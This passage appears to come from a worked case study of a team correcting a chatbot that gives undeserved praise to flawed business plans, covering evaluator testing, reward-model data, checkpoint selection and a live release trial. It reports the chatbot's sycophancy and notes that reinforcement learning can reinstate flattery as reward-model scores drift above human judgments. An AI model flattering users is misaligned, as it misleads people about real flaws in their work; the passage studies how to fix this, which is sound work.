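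The undeserved praise comes from an error that the evaluators share. The team uses the first 200 comparisons to test its evaluators on flawed plans, and they prefer the flattering reply 60% of the time. More of their verdicts would teach the reward model to reward flattery, so the team pays people with business experience to write 400 candid replies to flawed plans and 200 encouraging replies to sound ones. The encouraging replies are there so that the chatbot doesn't learn to criticise everything. If evaluators had preferred the candid reply 80% of the time, the $4,800 would have been better spent on about 7,000 more comparisons. The team should expect only a modest improvement from imitation, which closed about 5% of the gap on sycophancy for Chen's agents. If the praise persists on new plans, the next step is a different training method, such as adding a KL term, rather than another 600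 replies.

Nobody can write examples for the remaining faults because nobody can name them, so the team buys comparisons. Half of the prompts come from the unexplained complaints and half from recent traffic, because people who complain aren't typical users. Each pair gets one verdict, which was enough for training in Meta's experiment, except in a trial of 300 pairs that two evaluators judge separately. If they agree only about half the time, their choices are little better than chance, and the team should stop buying comparisons and investigate the complaints more closely.

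*Training.* The team fine-tunes the chatbot on both targeted sets, mixed with good answers to other prompts. It also pairs each correction with the faulty original and adds these pairs to the reward model's data, as Meta did for Hindi. Before reinforcement learning starts, the reward model must score candid answers higher on unseen flawed plans and encouraging answers higher on unseen sound ones. If it does not, the team must correct the reward model first, or reinforcement learning will bring the flattery back.

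*Stopping.* The team saves four copies during reinforcement learning and has three people compare each one with the current chatbot on 250 prompts. By majority vote, the copies win 54%, 58%, 59% and 55% of the time, while the reward model's estimates are 56%, 61%, 66% and 73%. The human results have a margin of error of about six points, which is too large to tell which copy is best. But there is no sign that training beyond the second copy helped, and the gap between the two sets of results widens, much as it did with Meta's version 12. The team keeps the second copy. If people had preferred the third 68% of the time, the team should have kept that one, even though the reward model's figure was above Meta's limit.

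The last $3,350 pays for comparisons of the second copy's own answers, a new reward model and one more round of training. Meta's reward models became outdated quickly, which supports this spending. If the existing reward model predicted the first few hundred new comparisons as well as it did the old ones, the team could save the rest of the money for the next fault it identifies.

Before release, the team gives the old and new versions the same test prompts. These include tables in unfamiliar formats, flawed novels, flawed marathon plans, sound business plans, harmless requests that sound harmful, and the tests for every earlier patch. The team delays the release if an old fault has returned, or if clearly more answers have gone from passing to failing than from failing to passing.

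The team then runs a live trial. If both faults disappeared and nothing else changed, complaints would fall by 14%, from 5 to 4.3 per 10,000 answers. The team needs about 1.5 million answers from each version to have an 80% chance of detecting that drop. Collecting them takes 11 days if each version gets 10% of traffic, so a seven-day trial like Meta's would be too short.

Complaints may not fall, because some people will dislike hearing that their business plan has a fatal flaw. If thumbs-down reactions rise only on responses about such plans, and readers find the criticism correct, the team should release the new version. If they rise on other subjects, the team should hold the release and read those conversations, even if the new version passed every offline test.
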